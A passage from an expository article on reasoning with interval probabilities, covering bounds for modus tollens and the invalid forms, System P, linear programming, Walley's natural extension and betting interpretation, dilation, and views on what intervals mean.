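Both premises must also reflect what the person knows at the same moment. Once someone finds the ground dry, P(not-W) becomes 1 and P(W|R) falls from 0.9 to 0, so they can't combine the new P(not-W) with the old P(W|R) to rule out rain.

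The person who has looked at the ground needs P(not-R|not-W), the probability of no rain given dry ground. P(W|R) alone puts no limit on it, as the sprinkler example shows. *Probabilistic Weak Contraposition* (2026) derives the bounds for exact and interval premises when P(not-W) is also available. In the rain example, the probability of rain with dry ground is at most 0.022 (a tenth of 0.22), and the probability of dry ground is at least 0.8, so the probability of rain given dry ground is at most 0.022/0.8, or about 0.03. In general, when x + y is more than 1, P(not-R|not-W) is at least (x + y − 1)/(xy).

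### The worst-value method for interval premises

A general method for interval premises starts from the bounds that hold when the premise probabilities are exact. The conclusion's lower probability is the smallest value that the lower bound takes anywhere in the premises' ranges, and its upper probability is the largest value that the upper bound takes there.

If a bound is monotonic in each premise's probability, it reaches its extreme value when each of those probabilities is at an endpoint of its interval, so finding that value only requires choosing the right endpoints. Jahn and Scheutz prove that the formulas connecting P(R), P(W|R) and the material conditional are monotonic in this way.

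The lower bound for modus tollens does not. Fix P(W|R) at 0.5 and raise P(not-W) from 0 to 1. The bound on P(not-R) starts at 1, falls to 0 when P(not-W) reaches 0.5, and climbs back to 1. It is 0 wherever x + y = 1, because rain could then be certain: if it is sure to rain, the probability of dry ground is exactly 1 − x. For x in [x′, x″] and y in [y′, y″], the tight lower bound on P(not-R) is therefore

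- (x′ + y′ − 1)/x′ if x′ + y′ is more than 1,
- (1 − x″ − y″)/(1 − x″) if x″ + y″ is less than 1,
- 0 otherwise.

Pfeifer and Kleiter's *Inference in Conditional Probability Logic* gives the wrong formulas for modus tollens (equation 8) and affirming the consequent (equation 11). Equation 8 pairs the lower end of each premise's interval with the upper end of the other's and takes the larger result. If P(W|R) and P(not-W) both lie in [0.5, 0.9], the pair x = 0.5, y = 0.9 gives 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 and the pair x = 0.9, y = 0.5 gives 0.4/0.9 = 0.44, so the printed lower bound for no rain is 0.8. But the tight lower bound is 0, because if rain is certain and wets the ground half the time, P(W|R) and P(not-W) are both 0.5, which the premises allow, and the probability of no rain is 0.

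With the earlier premises, [0.9, 0.95] and [0.8, 0.9], the printed formula gives 0.79 instead of the correct 0.78, so someone checking only one realistic example could easily miss the error.

Wallmann and Kleiter correctly treat conditionals with several consequents, such as "if it rains, the lawn and the path both get wet". Suppose this conditional has probability 0.5, a dry lawn has probability 0.3 and a dry path 0.4. By the bounds for "or", the probability that at least one of them stays dry is in [0.4, 0.7]. This interval contains 0.5, the value at which that probability and the conditional's probability add up to 1, so the lower bound for the probability of no rain is 0.

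The worst-value method also requires each premise to keep a single value throughout a calculation, as Jahn and Scheutz point out. Suppose the probability of rain, P(R), is in [0.4, 0.6] and P(W) is in [0.7, 0.8]. The material conditional has probability 1 − P(R) + P(R and W), and its lower bound is 0.7. The sum is 0.4 + 0.3 when P(R) is 0.6, and 0.6 + 0.1 when P(R) is 0.4. Adding the smallest value of each term gives 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, which is too low because it uses 0.6 for P(R) in the first term and 0.4 in the second.

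### Two invalid forms

Affirming the consequent is the inference from "if it rains, the ground gets wet" and "the ground is wet" to "it rained". Denying the antecedent goes from the same conditional and "it won't rain" to "the ground will stay dry". Both are invalid because something else, such as a sprinkler, could wet the ground, but the probabilities of their premises can still limit the probability of the conclusion.

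Affirming the consequent gives the same two upper limits on the probability of rain as modus tollens, because the probability of wet ground determines the probability of dry ground. With P(W) = w, these limits are w/x and (1 − w)/(1 − x). The lower limit is always 0, because something else could account for all the wet ground, so the premises can be evidence against rain but not for it.

If P(W|R) is in [0.9, 0.95] and P(W) is in [0.7, 0.8], the probability of rain is at most 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. Raising the probability of wet ground can lower this limit. Suppose wet ground has a probability of at least 0.98. Since P(W|R) is at most 0.95, the ground must be more likely to be wet without rain than with it. Dry ground has a probability of at most 0.02, and rain leaves the ground dry with a probability of at least 0.05, so the probability of rain is at most 0.02/0.05 = 0.4.

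For interval premises, the upper bound on P(R) is w″/x′ if w″ is less than x′, (1 − w′)/(1 − x″) if w′ is more than x″, and 1 otherwise. When both premises are in [0.5, 0.9], the upper bound is 1, because rain could be certain and wet the ground half the time, but Equation 11 gives 0.2. P(R) can have any value when P(W|R) equals P(W), although Pfeifer and Kleiter also state that it must then be 1. For example, if the ground gets wet nine times in ten whether or not it rains, P(W|R) and P(W) are both 0.9 however often it rains.

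Inferring rain from wet ground is still often sensible, because rain is the likely explanation. Sanfilippo, Gilio and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilities of conditionals and previsions of iterated conditionals*, discuss an example by the philosophers Igor Douven and Richard Dietz. Harry thinks Sue probably failed an exam, but is surprised to see her buying skiing equipment. He then hears that she will go on a skiing holiday if she passed, and it seems right for him to think it more likely that she did. Sanfilippo and colleagues' explanation is that the shopping has given Harry a further premise, that Sue is going skiing. They prove that learning both a conditional and its consequent can't lower the probability of the antecedent. For rain, suppose that P(R) was 0.4, that rain is certain to wet the ground, and that the ground gets wet on a fifth of rainless days. Finding it wet raises the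 probability of rain to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.12), or about 0.77. Calculating this requires a prior probability for rain and a probability for wet ground without rain, neither of which is among the premises of affirming the consequent.

Denying the antecedent starts from the same information as modus ponens, because the probability of no rain determines the probability of rain. With P(R) in [0.4, 0.6] and P(W|R) in [0.9, 0.95], modus ponens gave [0.36, 0.98] for wet ground, so the probability of dry ground is in [0.02, 0.64]. If x = P(W|R) and y = P(not-R), the lower bound for dry ground is (1 − x)(1 − y), which is high only when both premises are improbable. For example, if the cover is nearly always on (x = 0.1) and rain is nearly certain (y = 0.1), the probability that the ground stays dry is at least 0.81.

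The table lists the two invalid forms beside the two valid ones. In each row, x is P(W|R) and y is the probability of the other premise.

| Form | Other premise | Conclusion | Bounds on the conclusion | Both premises certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | R | W | xy to 1 − y(1 − x) | exactly 1 |
| Modus tollens | not-W | not-R | max(0, (x + y − 1)/x, (1 − x − y)/(1 − x)) to 1 | exactly 1 |
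| Denying the antecedent | not-R | not-W | (1 − x)(1 − y) to 1 − x(1 − y) | [0, 1] |
| Affirming the consequent | W | R | 0 to min(1, y/x, (1 − y)/(1 − x)) | [0, 1] |

The last column shows the difference between the valid and invalid forms. When the premises of an invalid form are certain, its conclusion can have any probability. Pfeifer and Kleiter compared the four forms at lower levels of certainty by averaging the bounds over all premise probabilities above a threshold, treating every value as equally likely. At high thresholds, the valid forms gave probable conclusions and narrow intervals. For the invalid forms, the average probability of the conclusion stayed near 0.5 and the intervals remained wide. Validity doesn't guarantee informative bounds, though, since the forms behind the paradoxes of the material conditional are valid and still give [0, 1].

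### The rules of System P

Many everyday conditionals have exceptions. Someone may reasonably believe "If it rains, the court gets wet" but withdraw the conclusion on learning that the court is covered. In 1990, Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor set out System P, a short list of rules for reasoning with such conditionals. Its main rules are And, Or and Cautious Monotonicity, and Cut follows from the list. On one interpretation, "if A, normally C" is true when C holds in all the most normal cases of A. On another, the rules are safe in Adams's sense, meaning that high enough probabilities for the premises guarantee a high probability for the conclusion. *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) calls System P "a long-time favourite" among logics that allow a conclusion to be withdrawn.

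In practice, premises have probabilities like 0.9, which may not be high enough. Gilio's *Precise Propagation of Upper and Lower Probability Bounds in System P* therefore derives the tight bounds for premises of any probability.

| Rule | Premises | Conclusion | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| And | P(B\|A) = x, P(C\|A) = y | P(B and C\|A) | max(0, x + y − 1) to min(x, y) |
| Cautious Monotonicity | P(C\|A) = x, P(B\|A) = y | P(C\|A and B) | max(0, (x + y − 1)/y) to min(1, x/y) |
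| Cut | P(C\|A and B) = x, P(B\|A) = y | P(C\|A) | xy to 1 − y(1 − x) |
| Or | P(C\|A) = x, P(C\|B) = y | P(C\|A or B) | xy/(x + y − xy) to (x + y − 2xy)/(1 − xy) |

The And rule applies the Fréchet bounds to the cases in which A is true. If the probability of wet ground given rain is in [0.9, 0.95] and the probability of wind given rain is in [0.7, 0.8], then the probability of both given rain is in [0.6, 0.8].

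Cautious Monotonicity uses the same two premises to find the probability of wet ground given rain and wind. At least 0.6 of the probability of rain goes to cases with both wind and wet ground, and 0.7 goes to cases with wind, so that probability is at least 0.6/0.7, or 0.86. The upper bound is 1, which gives [0.86, 1]. Without a probability for wind, the interval would be [0, 1], as it was when the cover was added to the "if" part. It is narrower here because most rain is windy, so windy rain can't differ that much from rain in general. A lower probability of wind can widen the interval in both directions, so with interval premises y takes its lower value at both ends.

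Cut works in the opposite direction and is modus ponens conditional on rain. If P(W|R and wind) is in [0.9, 0.95] and P(wind|R) is in [0.7, 0.8], then P(W|R) lies between 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 and 1 − 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.965. Here too, the upper bound on P(wind|R) has no effect.

The Or rule bounds the probability of a conclusion given that at least one of two conditions holds. Suppose rain wets the ground with probability in [0.9, 0.95] and the sprinkler with probability in [0.8, 0.9]. The probability of wet ground, given rain or the sprinkler, can be as low as 0.73, which is below the lower bounds of both premises. This happens if, for example, there are 80 rainy days and 90 sprinkler days, 72 days have both, and the ground gets wet only on those 72. Rain then wets the ground on 72 of 80 days (0.9) and the sprinkler on 72 of 90 (0.8), but 98 days have rain or the sprinkler, and 72/98 is 0.73. The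 upper bound, 0.97, is reached when rain and the sprinkler wet the ground on different days and the only days with both are those when it stays dry.

For premises with high probabilities, the bounds are easier to compare as doubts, where doubt is 1 minus the lower probability. If the doubts about x and y are d and e, Gilio's formulas give the conclusion a doubt of d + e for And, d/(1 − e) for Cautious Monotonicity, d + e − de for Cut and (d + e − 2de)/(1 − de) for Or. With doubts of 0.05 each, these come to 0.1, 0.053, 0.0975 and 0.095. None of the four exceeds d + e when d + e is at most 1, so the sum is a safe estimate for every rule.

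When the doubts are large, the exact formulas give noticeably tighter bounds than adding the doubts. In Gilio's party example, the doubt that the party will be quiet is 0.145 if Steve comes and 0.28 if Linda comes. For "if Linda or Steve comes", adding them gives 0.425 and the formula for Or gives 0.358. The example also contains a slip in the And step for a party that is both great and quiet, where the doubts of 0.0625 and 0.1 add up to 0.1625, not the printed 0.0725.

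## Computing the bounds from all the premises at once

The formulas for modus ponens, modus tollens and the other one-step inferences each apply to one arrangement of premises. A gardener who also has a view about the wind, the sprinkler or the chance of a completely dry day will rarely find a formula for that combination. The whole-set method needs no special formulas. The gardener writes every premise as a limit on the probabilities of the possible cases, then finds the smallest and largest probability of the conclusion among all the distributions that satisfy those limits.

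### The rain problem as a linear program

The unknowns are the probabilities of the four cases: p₁ for rain and wet ground, p₂ for rain and dry ground, p₃ for wet ground without rain, and p₄ for neither. The premises are that P(R) is in [0.4, 0.6] and P(W|R) is in [0.9, 0.95].

A bound on P(R) is linear because P(R) = p₁ + p₂. A bound on P(W|R) is a bound on the fraction p₁/(p₁ + p₂), but multiplying both sides by p₁ + p₂ makes it linear.

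| Premise | Constraint |
|---|---|
| P(R) is at least 0.4 | p₁ + p₂ ≥ 0.4 |
| P(R) is at most 0.6 | p₁ + p₂ ≤ 0.6 |
| P(W\|R) is at least 0.9 | p₁ ≥ 0.9(p₁ + p₂) |
| P(W\|R) is at most 0.95 | p₁ ≤ 0.95(p₁ + p₂) |

The four probabilities must also be at least 0 and add up to 1. The task is to minimise P(W) = p₁ + p₃ under these constraints, and then to maximise it.

The distributions that satisfy the constraints form a solid with flat faces. P(W) changes at a constant rate along any straight line through the solid, so the smallest and largest values of P(W) occur at corners. The solid has eight corners. At each one, P(R) and P(W|R) are each at an end of their interval, and on days without rain the ground gets wet either never or always.

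| P(R) | P(W\|R) | P(W), never wet without rain | P(W), always wet without rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.9 | **0.36** | 0.96 |
| 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.38 | **0.98** |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.94 |
| 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.97 |

The smallest value is 0.36 and the largest is 0.98, the same interval that the law of total probability gave for modus ponens. For larger problems, a computer usually runs the simplex method, which moves from corner to corner as long as the value improves.

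Each extra premise adds a constraint. Suppose the gardener also thinks the probability of neither rain nor wet ground is at least 0.3, so p₄ ≥ 0.3. Since P(W) = 1 − p₂ − p₄ and p₂ is at least 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02, P(W) is now at most 1 − 0.02 − 0.3 = 0.68. The lower bound stays at 0.36, because the distribution that reaches it already has p₄ = 0.6.

Boole set up the same system of constraints in 1854. According to Walley, Pelessoni and Vicig's *Direct Algorithms for Checking Coherence and Making Inferences from Conditional Probability Assessments*, the most efficient of his methods eliminates the unknown probabilities one at a time until only the conclusion's probability remains. Elimination works with letters as well as numbers, so it can produce a general formula, whereas linear programming gives only the two numerical bounds for one set of premise probabilities. Both methods require a lot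 of computation for long lists of premises, because the number of possible cases can double with every new statement.

### Lower probability as a betting rate

Walley's theory gives the same numbers without referring to unknown probabilities. In *Measures of uncertainty in expert systems* (Walley, 1996), the lower probability of rain is the highest price a person is prepared to pay for a ticket that pays 1 if it rains and nothing otherwise. The upper probability is the lowest price at which they are prepared to sell the ticket. More exactly, someone with the interval [0.4, 0.6] will buy at any price below 0.4 and sell at any price above 0.6. Between the two prices, either choice may be reasonable.

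The payments are in units of utility, so each further unit is worth as much to the person as the last. Money has this property only roughly and for small sums. Walley concedes that the idea of buying and selling such tickets is somewhat artificial, but uses it because it gives the numbers a definite meaning from which the rules for calculating with them follow.

Each premise in the rain problem corresponds to one bet. Let R also equal 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, and likewise for W. Buying the rain ticket for 0.4 then brings a net gain of R − 0.4, which is 0.6 if it rains and −0.4 if it doesn't. A bet on wet ground given rain is cancelled unless it rains, so at a price of 0.9 its net gain is R(W − 0.9).

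| Premise | Bet | R and W | R and not-W | No rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(R) is at least 0.4 | R − 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| P(R) is at most 0.6 | 0.6 − R | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| P(W\|R) is at least 0.9 | R(W − 0.9) | 0.1 | −0.9 | 0 |
| P(W\|R) is at most 0.95 | R(0.95 − W) | −0.05 | 0.95 | 0 |

Other acceptable bets follow from these by the rules listed in *Imprecise probabilities and some aspects of their connection with GTP* (De Cooman, 2010). A person should accept any bet that can gain and can't lose, refuse any that can lose and can't gain, and treat sums and multiples of acceptable bets as acceptable. This makes betting a kind of deduction, in which the premises are the bets a person accepts at the start and the conclusions are the bets they can build from them.

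### Premises that guarantee a loss

Before drawing conclusions, a person should check that the premises can all be true at once. Suppose P(R) is at least 0.6, P(W) is at most 0.5, and R entails W. The first premise makes the bet R − 0.6 acceptable, and the second makes 0.5 − W acceptable. Someone who takes both bets gets the following results.

| Possible case | R − 0.6 | 0.5 − W | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
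| R and W | 0.4 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| not-R and W | −0.6 | −0.5 | −1.1 |
| neither | −0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 |

The total is at best −0.1, so the person loses at least 0.1 whatever the weather does, which is called a sure loss. Assessments avoid sure loss if no combination of the bets they support, with stakes of 0 or more, loses at least some fixed amount in every possible case.

Assessments avoid sure loss exactly when at least one probability distribution satisfies all the bounds, so a sure loss shows that the credal set is empty, even if nobody will ever offer bets on the premises about the weather. *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025) gives an intuitive reason why allowing intervals doesn't weaken the protection against sure loss. Someone who buys only below 0.4 and sells only above 0.6 bets more cautiously than someone who trades at 0.5 in both directions, so if exact probabilities are safe,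 the wider limits are too.

The bets also show which premises conflict, here P(R) ≥ 0.6 and P(not-W) ≥ 0.5. Rain and dry ground can't occur together, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 1, but the two lower bounds add up to 1.1. Walley and colleagues suggest two automatic repairs. One subtracts the same amount from every lower probability, here 0.05, which leaves P(R) ≥ 0.55 and P(W) ≤ 0.55. The other multiplies them all by the same factor, here 10/11, which gives about 0.545 for both limits.

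Both repairs assume that the two premises are equally at fault. If the limit on wet ground comes from years of records and the forecast from one unreliable app, revising the forecast alone makes more sense.

### Coherence

Premises can avoid sure loss and still include a bound that is looser than the other premises imply. Suppose that R entails W, that P(R) is at least 0.4, and that the person gives 0.3 as the lower probability of wet ground. No combination of bets guarantees the person a loss. But a ticket on wet ground pays whenever a ticket on rain does, so someone who will pay almost 0.4 for the rain ticket should also be willing to pay almost 0.4 for the wet-ground ticket. The lower probability of wet ground should therefore be at least 0.4.

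Walley calls assessments coherent if no combination of the acceptable bets implies a higher buying price than the one stated. In the example, coherence requires raising 0.3 to at least 0.4. Miranda describes this as the smallest possible correction, since it adds only what the other assessments already imply. Incoherence of this kind is less serious than a sure loss, which requires giving up a premise, because an incoherent lower probability is only weaker than it could be.

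For exact probabilities the distinction disappears, because any set of them that avoids sure loss is also coherent.

Some ways of constructing an interval guarantee that it is coherent. Suppose a forecast gives rain a probability of 0.5, and a person gives the forecast a weight of 0.8 and complete ignorance the remaining 0.2. The lower probability of rain is then 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and the upper probability is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. *Improved linear programming methods for checking avoiding sure loss* (2018) calls such a model a linear-vacuous mixture and derives its coherence from a theorem of Walley's.

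### Natural extension

The person wants a lower probability for wet ground, but none of the four premises is directly about wet ground. This lower probability, called the natural extension, is the highest price for the wet-ground ticket that follows from the bets the person has already accepted.

In two steps, a person can turn 0.36 into a ticket that pays 1 if it rains and the ground gets wet. They first buy 0.9 of a rain ticket at 0.4 per ticket, which costs 0.36. If it doesn't rain, they lose that money. If it rains, they receive 0.9, exactly enough to buy a ticket on wet ground at the conditional price of 0.9.

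In symbols, the stakes are 0.9 on the first bet and 1 on the second:

0.9(R − 0.4) + R(W − 0.9) = 0.9R − 0.36 + RW − 0.9R = RW − 0.36

RW is 1 only when it rains and the ground gets wet, so it never exceeds W. The combination therefore never pays more than W − 0.36, the gain from buying the wet-ground ticket for 0.36.

| Possible case | Combined bets | W − 0.36 |
|---|---|---|
| R and W | 0.64 | 0.64 |
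| R and not-W | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| not-R and W | −0.36 | 0.64 |
| neither | −0.36 | −0.36 |

Anyone who accepts the combined bets should accept a ticket that does at least as well in every case, so the lower probability of wet ground is at least 0.36.

Walley's general formula extends this to any list of premises. Let G₁ to Gₖ be the bets that correspond to the premises. The natural extension to W is the largest number μ for which there are stakes λ₁ to λₖ, all at least 0, such that in every possible case

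W − μ ≥ λ₁G₁ + λ₂G₂ + … + λₖGₖ.

The upper probability of W comes from the same formula for dry ground. Since P(W|R) is at most 0.95, P(not-W|R) is at least 0.05, which makes the bet R(not-W − 0.05) acceptable. This is the last bet in the list of premises in another form. With a stake of 0.05 on rain and 1 on this bet, the total is

0.05(R − 0.4) + R(not-W − 0.05) = R × not-W − 0.02,

which never exceeds not-W − 0.02. The lower probability of dry ground is therefore at least 0.02, and the upper probability of wet ground is at most 0.98.

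### Why the two methods agree

The bets show that 0.36 is a safe lower bound but not that it is the best one. To show that, we can use the distributions in the credal set. Under any of them, the average gain from R − 0.4 is P(R) − 0.4, which is at least 0 because the distribution satisfies the premise. The same is true of the other three bets, and so of any combination of the four with stakes of 0 or more. If W − μ is never below such a combination, its average gain, P(W) − μ, must also be at least 0. So μ is at most P(W) under every distribution that satisfies the premises.

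One of those distributions has P(W) = 0.36, and the bets reach μ = 0.36. A guaranteed price can never exceed a possible probability, so no possible distribution has a lower P(W) and no bets reach a higher μ.

In linear programming, such a pair of problems is called a primal problem and its dual. A theorem guarantees that their best values are equal whenever the premises avoid sure loss.

| | Distributions | Bets |
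|---|---|---|
| Unknowns | Probability of each possible case | Stake on each premise |
| Constraints | One for each premise | One for each possible case |
| Goal | Smallest P(W) | Largest μ |

Walley and colleagues call the calculation with bets direct, because it works with the assessments themselves, and the one with distributions indirect. They prefer the direct method as simpler in theory and computation. Having both is most useful to readers, because together they form a proof that is easy to check without trusting the software that produced it. The two stakes show that P(W) is at least 0.36, and a distribution that satisfies the premises with P(W) = 0.36 shows that this lower bound can't be raised.

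The stakes also show how much each premise affects the bounds. The calculation of the lower bound, 0.36, puts no stake on the upper probability of rain or the upper value of P(W|R), so changing either one slightly doesn't affect that bound. The stake on P(R) ≥ 0.4 is 0.9, so raising the 0.4 to 0.41 raises the lower bound by 0.009. In the calculation of the upper bound, the stake on the same premise is 0.05, so the same change moves the upper bound by only 0.0005.

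Walley has a general argument against replacing intervals like [0.36, 0.98] with narrower ones, which people sometimes want because they find the wide ones too cautious. Any further judgement that is consistent with a person's premises should also be consistent with the conclusions drawn from them. Suppose a rule gave P(W) ≥ 0.5 for the rain problem. The person might then add that the probability of rain is exactly 0.4 and that the ground never gets wet without rain. Both statements fit the original premises, but together they make P(W) at most 0.38, which contradicts the rule's conclusion. The rule must have relied on an assumption that the person never made. Natural extension gives the narrowest intervals that always meet this consistency requirement.

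### Premises other than intervals

The same method accepts judgements that contain no numbers. Walley's example is a football match that the home team can win, draw or lose. A person thinks that the home team probably won't win, that a win is more probable than a draw, and that a draw is more probable than a loss. These judgements become the constraints P(win) ≤ 1/2 and P(win) ≥ P(draw) ≥ P(loss). The corners of the credal set are the distributions (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) for win, draw and loss. The probability is therefore in [1/3, 1/2] for a win, [1/4, 1/2] for a draw and [0, 1/3] for a loss.

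If the person now learns that the home team didn't lose, the probability of a win is at least 1/2, because a win was at least as probable as a draw. The three intervals alone don't guarantee this, because they allow a win to have probability 1/3 and a draw 1/2, which would make the probability of a win given no loss only 2/5. For this reason Walley bases the theory on lower previsions instead of lower probabilities. Lower previsions are highest buying prices for any uncertain reward, including rewards such as "gain 1 if the team wins, lose 1 if it draws".

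Martin (2022) gives an example with varying rewards in the lecture slides *Imprecise-Probabilistic Foundations of Statistics*, taken from Miranda and de Cooman. A ball is drawn from a bag of blue, green and red balls. One ticket pays 0, 10 or 5 if the ball is blue, green or red, respectively, and a person will pay up to 5 for it. A second ticket pays 9, 0 or 5, and the person will pay up to 4. The person should then pay up to 2.8 for a third ticket that pays 4, 2 or 3. Buying a fifth of the second ticket at its stated price brings a net gain of 1, −0.8 or 0.2, while buying the third ticket for 2.8 brings 1.2, −0.8 or 0.2, which is never worse. No other combination of the first two tickets supports a higher price.

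### Updating on wet ground

The premises can also bound the probability that it rained, given that the ground is wet. This probability is P(R|W) = p₁/(p₁ + p₃).

Walley's answer is the generalised Bayes rule, which can be explained with a bet on rain, bought at price x and called off unless the ground is wet. The bet's net gain is W(R − x), which is 1 − x if it rained, −x if the ground got wet some other way, and 0 if the ground is dry. In Walley (1996), the lower probability of R given W is the value of x at which the lower prevision of this bet, meaning its lowest average gain over the credal set, is exactly 0. This is the highest price at which the bet doesn't lose on average under any distribution in the set.

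The average gain is (1 − x)p₁ − xp₃. It is lowest when p₁ is smallest and p₃ is largest, and both happen in the same distribution, with p₁ = 0.36 and p₃ = 0.6. The lowest average gain is 0.36 − 0.96x, which is 0 when x = 0.375, the lower probability. The upper probability is 1, because the sprinkler may never run, in which case only rain can explain wet ground. So P(R|W) is in [0.375, 1].

When the condition has a positive lower probability, as wet ground does here, the rule is equivalent to applying Bayes' rule to every distribution in the credal set and taking the lowest and highest results. The lowest is 0.36/0.96 = 0.375. Walley also gives a shortcut using odds for cases with only two hypotheses, such as rain and no rain. The lower odds on rain are 0.4 to 0.6, or 2/3. Wet ground has a probability of at least 0.9 with rain and at most 1 without it, so the likelihood ratio is at least 0.9.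 Multiplying the lower odds by this ratio gives odds of 0.6, or a probability of 0.6/1.6 = 0.375.

Linear programming works here too, although P(R|W) is a fraction. Dividing the four case probabilities by P(W) turns the fraction into a single unknown to minimise. The constraints stay linear, but the divided probabilities of just the wet cases, instead of all four, must now add up to 1.

Before looking at the ground, the person gave rain a probability of at least 0.4, so the lower probability has fallen even though the ground is wet. This can happen because the premises don't limit how often the ground gets wet without rain. If a sprinkler soaks it on every rainless day, the ground is wet on all rainless days but only nine in ten rainy ones, so wet ground is slight evidence against rain. Dry ground would also widen the interval, to about [0.03, 1]. When the interval widens whichever result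 is observed, the effect is called dilation.

The calculation needs all the premises. The intervals [0.4, 0.6] for rain and [0.36, 0.98] for wet ground are not enough on their own. They allow rain and wet ground never to occur together, and they also allow the ground to be wet only when it rains, so P(R|W) could be anything from 0 to 1.

### Conditions that may have probability zero

In the rain problem, P(R) is at least 0.4, so rain has a positive probability. Without that premise, multiplying a conditional probability by P(R) can hide a contradiction. Suppose a person states only that, given rain, wet ground has a probability of at least 0.6 and dry ground a probability of at least 0.5. These bounds contradict each other because the two probabilities must add up to 1. But the linear constraints p₁ ≥ 0.6(p₁ + p₂) and p₂ ≥ 0.5(p₁ + p₂) both hold when p₁ and p₂ are 0. A program that used them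 would report no conflict and conclude that the probability of rain is 0.

The same gap appears in the bets, which together pay R(W − 0.6) + R(not-W − 0.5) = −0.1R. The person loses 0.1 if it rains, but if it doesn't rain, both bets are called off and the person loses nothing, so there is no sure loss.

Walley and colleagues therefore use a stricter test, which they call avoiding uniform loss. Assessments fail it if some combination of their bets loses whenever at least one of those bets goes ahead. The two statements about rainy days fail, as they should. Restoring the premise P(R) ≥ 0.4 and adding a stake of 0.1 on R − 0.4 changes the total to −0.1R + 0.1R − 0.04 = −0.04, a sure loss. The two tests always agree if every condition has a positive lower probability.

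The main example is a tournament between three football teams, X, Y and Z, who play each other once. The three matches have 27 possible combinations of results, and a person gives each an exact probability. The combinations in which X wins the tournament on points have a total probability of 0.325. Five more, with a total probability of 0.205, leave X level on points with at least one other team, and goals scored or a random draw then decide the winner. The probability that X wins the tournament is therefore in [0.325, 0.53]. The person then gives a lower and an upper probability that X wins in each of the five tied cases. These intervals are wide, and the one for three draws is [0, 1], but together they narrow the probability that X wins the tournament to [0.3955, 0.4945].

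The stricter test, for uniform loss, can find errors that the test for sure loss misses. In a variation of the example, the person gives the ten bounds for tied cases but not the 27 exact probabilities. They have said that X wins with a probability of at least 0.6 in one tie and at least 0.65 in another. If they now say that X wins with a probability of at most 0.5 given that one of these two ties occurs, they contradict themselves, because a mixture of values of 0.6 or more can't be 0.5 or less. But the assessments avoid sure loss, because it is possible that no tie occurs, in which case all the bets are off. When the 27 exact probabilities are included, one of the two ties has a probability of 0.04, and the same error becomes a sure loss.

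Conditions with probability zero can also undermine inferences from consistent premises. Suppose that rain is certain to wet the ground, and that the ground is certain to stay dry if it doesn't rain. We want P(R|W), the probability of rain given wet ground. Together, the premises make the probability of wet ground without rain 0, so P(R|W) = 1 in every distribution where wet ground has positive probability, and the usual linear program gives this answer. But the premises also allow rain to have probability 0. Wet ground would then have probability 0 too, and the premises would not constrain P(R|W). The natural extension therefore gives a lower probability of 0. Adding a premise such as P(R) ≥ 0.4 changes this to exactly 1.

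To get such cases right, Walley and colleagues reduce each betting rate by a tiny amount, typically between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻¹⁰, before solving the linear program. In the example, the bet on dry ground given no rain then pays that tiny amount on dry, rainless days, while a bet on rain given wet ground pays nothing. The first bet can no longer support the second, so the lower probability comes out as 0. The correct value is the limit as the reduction shrinks to 0.

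The trick can fail if the reduction is too large. In an artificial example with six assessments, a reduction of 10⁻⁸ gives a lower probability of 0, although the correct value is 15/16. Solving the program again with no reduction reveals the error, because the two answers differ. The paper also gives a slower algorithm that is always exact. For a conclusion without a condition, such as P(W), one ordinary linear program is enough once the premises have passed the test for uniform loss.

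### What does the interval refer to?

Walley rejects the sensitivity analysis interpretation as a general account of interval probabilities, calling it "both misleading and unnecessary". On this interpretation, "the probability of wet ground is between 0.36 and 0.98" means that a correct probability lies somewhere in that range.

Walley thinks this interpretation is misleading because in most problems nobody can explain what the underlying exact probability would be. The two conflicting forecasts of rain may be such a case. Better information may narrow the interval, but that doesn't mean the interval could shrink to a point. Walley compares this to dating Aristotle's life between 400 and 300 B.C. The dates can become more accurate, but they will still span a lifetime. He also thinks the interpretation is unnecessary, because the betting rates alone justify every rule of the theory. A coherent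 lower probability is always the lowest value over some set of distributions, but Walley regards this as a convenient mathematical fact that doesn't show that one member of the set is the true one.

Walley does accept the reading where there really is an unknown probability, such as the chance of drawing a red ball from an urn of unknown composition. The groundskeeper's record is arguably another example, if the ground gets wet on a stable proportion of rainy days and the record is too short to determine that proportion exactly.

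Those who assume a single correct distribution can point out that, for a finite problem, the assumption doesn't change the calculation. Miranda notes that a person may make this assumption, admit to knowing only that the distribution lies in the credal set, and draw the same inferences from the set as from the betting rates. This reading remains common. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) presents it alongside the reading based on buying and selling prices, and describes it as the robust Bayesian view, in which the true distribution is an unknown member of the set. It also has a practical advantage over Walley's account, because further records can show whether an interval for an unknown frequency is correct. A betting rate can be unwise, but there is no unknown true value to check it against.

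*An Ambiguous State Machine* (2025) offers a different defence, based on the person's state of mind. It revives an argument by the statistician Cedric Smith that someone with an interval can be treated as having one "medial" probability inside it, which guides all their choices. The argument requires the interval to exclude 0 and 1, so it doesn't apply to the vacuous interval from 0 to 1.

Ellsberg's urn, which holds thirty red marbles and sixty that are blue or yellow, is the standard evidence against a hidden exact probability. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference requires red to be more probable than blue, and the second requires the reverse, so no single distribution explains both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Katie Steele concluded that a set of distributions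 can make these choices rational only if the person's beliefs are really indeterminate. If the person had an exact probability but couldn't identify it, the choices would have to fit that probability, and none fits. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein suggest instead that people may be suspicious of bets on the urn because, outside the laboratory, a person who offers a bet often knows something that the other side doesn't. If so, the choices are weak evidence about the form of their beliefs.

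The urn also shows that the two questions are separate. It has a definite proportion of blue marbles, so an interval for the chance of blue can bound an unknown number even if the person betting on blue has no exact degree of belief.

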